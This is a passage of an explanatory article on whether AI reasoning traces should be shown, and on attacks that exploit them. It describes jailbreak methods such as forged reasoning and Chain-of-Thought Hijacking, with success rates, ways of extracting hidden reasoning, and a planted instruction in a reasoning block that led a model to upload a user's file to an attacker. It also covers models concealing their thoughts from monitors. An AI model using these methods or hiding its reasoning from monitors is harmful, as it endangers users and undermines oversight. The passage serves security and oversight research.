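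The attack worked less often on GLM-5.2, which carried out the first task in 16% of runs and never completed the second when the text followed its own style and included the tags. Reasoning in GLM's style worked on MiniMax in 20% and 14% of runs, while MiniMax's style almost never worked on GLM. The imitations came from traces in which the target had worked through the same tasks, so they contained the model's own plan as well as its style, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

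Still, the difference between 0% and 50% is the best evidence in these studies that access to a model's reasoning can help an attacker. The researchers assumed the attacker would get this reasoning by running the open-weight model privately. Someone attacking an application built on R1 could do the same, so hiding the reasoning in that application would not prevent the attack.

It is harder, but still possible, to obtain examples of reasoning from a closed model that hides it. Wu and colleagues describe a competition in which participants extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

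### Attacks that need no visible trace

Other attacks exploit a model's reasoning whether or not anyone can read it. HiddenLayer's forged think tags are one example, and later researchers have automated similar attacks. *BrainwashedLLM* (2026) describes a method that trains a small model on the attacker's own computer to write misleading reasoning. The attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack, yet the resulting text also works on much larger models.

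Zhao and colleagues' attack, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, puts a long, harmless puzzle before the harmful request. An attacking model improves the prompt based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, but doesn't use the content of the reasoning trace. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against Grok 3 Mini, 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 94% against both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. It also succeeded 100% of the time against R1.

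Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what they call refusal dilution. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. When they removed it, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%, which indicates that the pattern helps cause refusals. In tests with about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning, the pattern weakened as the model spent longer on the puzzle, and the model's attention to the harmful part of the prompt fell.

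In a smaller test on another model, s1-32B, they varied the length of the reasoning directly. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning short, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The pattern was less clear in GPT-5-mini, where the puzzle attack succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. Trace filtering would not change any of these results, because the software deletes the reasoning only after the model has done it.

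## Whether users should see a model's reasoning

Operators can follow Trend Micro's advice to filter R1's trace because they receive the whole text. Companies that run closed models decide for their customers how much reasoning to show. Their policies have changed several times since 2024, and security was only one of the reasons.

### What the companies show

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, the company's first reasoning model: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train o1's reasoning to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. It gave users a model-generated summary and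 trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer.

DeepSeek displayed R1's full reasoning trace in January 2025. Within weeks, OpenAI expanded the reasoning summaries for its o3-mini model. The earlier, less detailed summaries had made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI said that the model reviews its raw trace, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. Some users complained that they still got only a summary.

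Anthropic went further on 24 February 2025 and showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), it called this a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models. It switched to summaries with Claude 4, as its *Extended thinking* explains. Google also moved Gemini to summaries in 2025. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement a year later.

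| Company | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary (o1, o3-mini) | Raw trace hidden (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Raw trace (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Summary on request, no raw trace |
| Google | Raw trace in early reasoning models | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace (R1) | Raw trace (V4-Flash) |

The OpenAI and DeepSeek entries for late 2026 come from *Capable yet Parsimonious* by Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), who tested both models in September. Anthropic has become the most restrictive since its experiment with Claude 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return no readable reasoning unless a developer asks for a summary. Some of these models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. Customers still pay for every token of the hidden reasoning.

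### The case for showing the trace

A correct answer can come from faulty reasoning, and Luo and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the answer cannot tell. This matters most when a person has to justify a decision step by step. Anthropic gave a similar reason for showing Claude 3.7's reasoning. It thought this would make answers easier to check and might help users get better ones.

Developers can use the trace to find out which instruction a model misread and to find their own security mistakes. Trend Micro's testers noticed the leaked API key because R1 displayed it, and an operator who tests an application with the trace visible could find the same fault before release. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models begin with a few more detailed lines, which Anthropic's documentation describes as particularly helpful for prompt engineering.

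Outside researchers depend on readable traces too. Zhou and colleagues could measure harmful text in R1's reasoning, and Otroshi Shahreza could count hidden leaks, only because the models they studied showed their traces. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, argues that safety research on commercial models is now done largely without such traces. He thinks wider access would let many groups contribute to oversight, which only a few people inside the companies do now.

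That study also provides an argument for showing users the reasoning, since they cannot remove private data from text they cannot read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send the hidden trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns it with the next message, so the companies do not have to store it. People who publish records of their sessions often publish these blocks too.

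The researchers decoded the hidden reasoning blocks in 6,708 public sessions and found at least one real sensitive item in 4.9% of the sessions. In sessions from ordinary users rather than benchmark tests, they recovered 704 private items, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Leaks often occurred when a user asked the model to clean up or anonymize a session, because the model's hidden reasoning listed the secrets it had to remove, and a user who carefully checked only the visible text would still have published them.

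### The case for hiding it

Trend Micro described two security risks of showing users a model's reasoning: it could leak secrets, and it could help attackers jailbreak the model. The evidence for leaks is strong, but the evidence that reading the reasoning helps with jailbreaks is more mixed. Eight days before Trend Micro's report, Anthropic had warned that attackers might use Claude's visible reasoning to plan better jailbreaks.

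A trace can also contain harmful text that the answer leaves out. In one test from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why certain cars are easy to steal, but to output only advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded trace described several theft methods. This is one fairly mild example, but it shows that the pattern Zhou and colleagues measured in R1 also occurs in a heavily safeguarded closed model.

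A company could train its models to keep harmful content out of their traces, but a model might then learn to hide a bad plan instead of abandoning it, which would make the trace less useful for monitoring. Hiding traces from users lets the company avoid this training without exposing users to harmful content in the traces. Anthropic raised a related worry, which it described as much more speculative, that models might deliberately conceal some of their thoughts if they learn in training that those thoughts will be displayed.

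Another objection is that users may mistake the trace for a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's results at the time suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss". A plausible trace could therefore make a user too confident in a wrong answer. But this is a better reason to warn users than to hide the trace. Summarizing an unfaithful trace does not make it more faithful, and the summarizing model may leave out the detail that would have made a reader suspicious.

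The main commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning is to prevent distillation. With full traces, a competitor can train its own model on the intermediate steps as well as the answers. DeepSeek showed how useful this is when it trained smaller models on R1's outputs. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding o1's trace.

Anthropic also presents distillation as a safety problem. In *Preserved thinking*, it describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts and argues that a copied model can gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks or weapons development. This concern is reasonable, though it coincides with Anthropic's business interest. It has little bearing on an operator who uses R1, because DeepSeek has already published the model's parameters and a competitor can generate as many R1 traces as it likes.

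### Who can hide R1's trace, and from whom

An operator that filters the trace protects information found only in its own application, such as its system prompt, customer records and the documents it loads. Attackers can still study a downloaded copy of R1, and DeepSeek could not prevent this even by hiding the trace in its own chatbot. The provider of a closed model can hide the reasoning from everyone, but then operators cannot read it either.

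An operator running R1 can hide the trace from users but still send the full text to a safety monitoring program. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reading traces can catch some intentions to misbehave, but that changes in how developers train models could remove this opportunity. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their traces show when asked to control it. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the trace.

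Operators who keep traces for monitoring have to protect them as carefully as the secrets they may contain. Without that protection, traces can be exposed, as a million log entries were in DeepSeek's open database.

Only the provider of a closed model can monitor its raw trace, so an operator can miss an attack hidden there. The researchers who decoded the encrypted blocks also planted an instruction inside one and added that block to an unrelated conversation. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The model treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that also uploaded the presentation to an attacker's server. Someone reading the conversation could have spotted the upload in the script, but not the instruction that caused it.

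### How well hiding works

Wu and colleagues describe a competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which attempts to extract the o1 models' hidden reasoning succeeded only occasionally. By 2026, researchers had much more reliable methods.

Lu and colleagues tested two open-weight Qwen3 models as if their traces were hidden, so they could compare the extracted text with the real trace. On an overlap scale from 0 to 1, simply asking the 14-billion-parameter model to repeat its reasoning scored 0.132. Their best method scored 0.482, which is still far from a word-for-word copy. They did not try the method on commercial models, whose terms restrict this kind of extraction.

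The August 2026 work on encrypted blocks tested commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers recovered traces for 120 programming problems per model and compared their length with the number of reasoning tokens the company had billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and 82 to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length. The recovered traces contained about five times as much text as the official summaries. The researchers could not check the wording against the originals, and matching lengths do not prove that the words match. But some recovered text contained working details from users' sessions, including secrets absent from the visible conversation, so the traces are unlikely to be wholly invented.

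Another researcher had already warned the companies in May 2026 that the blocks could be reused outside their original conversations, but they did not acknowledge any security implications at first. After receiving the August study's results, all three companies responded, and the attacks stopped working.

Anthropic has since said that its API now checks that an encrypted block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. The check covers every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on four other recent models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. On four of its models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use the reasoning inside. Anthropic also prevents its other models from reading blocks made by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Because of these measures, developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation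 for legitimate reasons now have to change their software.

The fixes address the reuse of encrypted blocks, but there are other ways to extract a trace. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) induced models to repeat their own reasoning later in the same conversation. They first measured the accuracy of the recovered traces on three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. For 30.8 to 66.4% of questions, depending on the model, the recovered trace was within 10% of the original's length and at least 90% of its tokens matched exactly.

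Qu and colleagues then tested five closed Gemini and Claude models, where they could check the recovered traces only against the reported length and any available summary. They recovered 17,645 tokens of a Gemini 3.5 trace that Google's API reported as 18,119 tokens long. Many other traces, though far from all, also matched closely in length and content. They found that withholding the token counts and summaries that had guided their attack did not fully prevent it.

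Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities may not need its hidden reasoning. Luo and colleagues had models write new reasoning in a visible part of the output, with the hidden reasoning switched off where possible. On 80 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.0% without reasoning, 91.3% with visible reasoning and 97.5% with its normal hidden reasoning. The visible reasoning evidently helped, although it was not the trace the model would otherwise have hidden. The results may not apply to Anthropic's newest models, which reject an API setting that the test relied on.

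*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (August 2026) describes models that invent a detailed reasoning trace from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. In the study, a small Qwen model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers scored 68.4% on a mathematics test, and adding invented traces to the training data raised the score to 76.0%. Protecting the real trace cannot prevent this, because the method uses only what the company chooses to show.

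Hiding reasoning makes it harder to obtain but does not reliably keep it secret. Beurer-Kellner calls encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" because the model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Trend Micro's advice to keep secrets out of the system prompt applies to closed models too.

### Summaries, redaction and selective access

Summaries show users roughly how a model approached a problem, but not in enough detail to check every step. They also protect against distillation less than their length suggests. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on several kinds of material, and their ratios imply that training on summaries achieved about 77% of the average benchmark performance that training on real traces did, compared with about 46% for answers alone. A company that wants to prevent copying therefore has a reason to withhold summaries too. This may help explain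 why Anthropic now omits them by default, though the benefit Anthropic cites is that answers start to appear sooner.

Summaries don't remove the security risks either. Kuo and colleagues used summarized reasoning to build their jailbreak of o1. OpenAI said it removed unsafe content from o3-mini's summaries, but an API key is not unsafe in that sense, and a summarizing model could repeat one unless instructed to leave out secrets.

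Redaction removes only the dangerous parts of the trace and leaves most of it readable. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning contained potentially harmful material on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest of the reasoning was unavailable. It expected this to happen rarely. Redaction depends on software that can detect the material, and Ahrend and colleagues found that detectors often missed private data in the output of a distilled R1. Redaction therefore suits rare, recognizable topics better than an operator's secrets, which can look like any other text.

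A company can also show full traces to selected customers. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on its cloud service AWS, told customers who needed Claude 4's full reasoning to contact their account team. Customers can then use the traces for debugging and audits under a contract, and the provider knows who receives them. But the provider also chooses who examines its model, so independent researchers may be left out.

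An operator running R1 can, without anyone's permission, give its developers and security staff the full reasoning trace while sending users only the answer.
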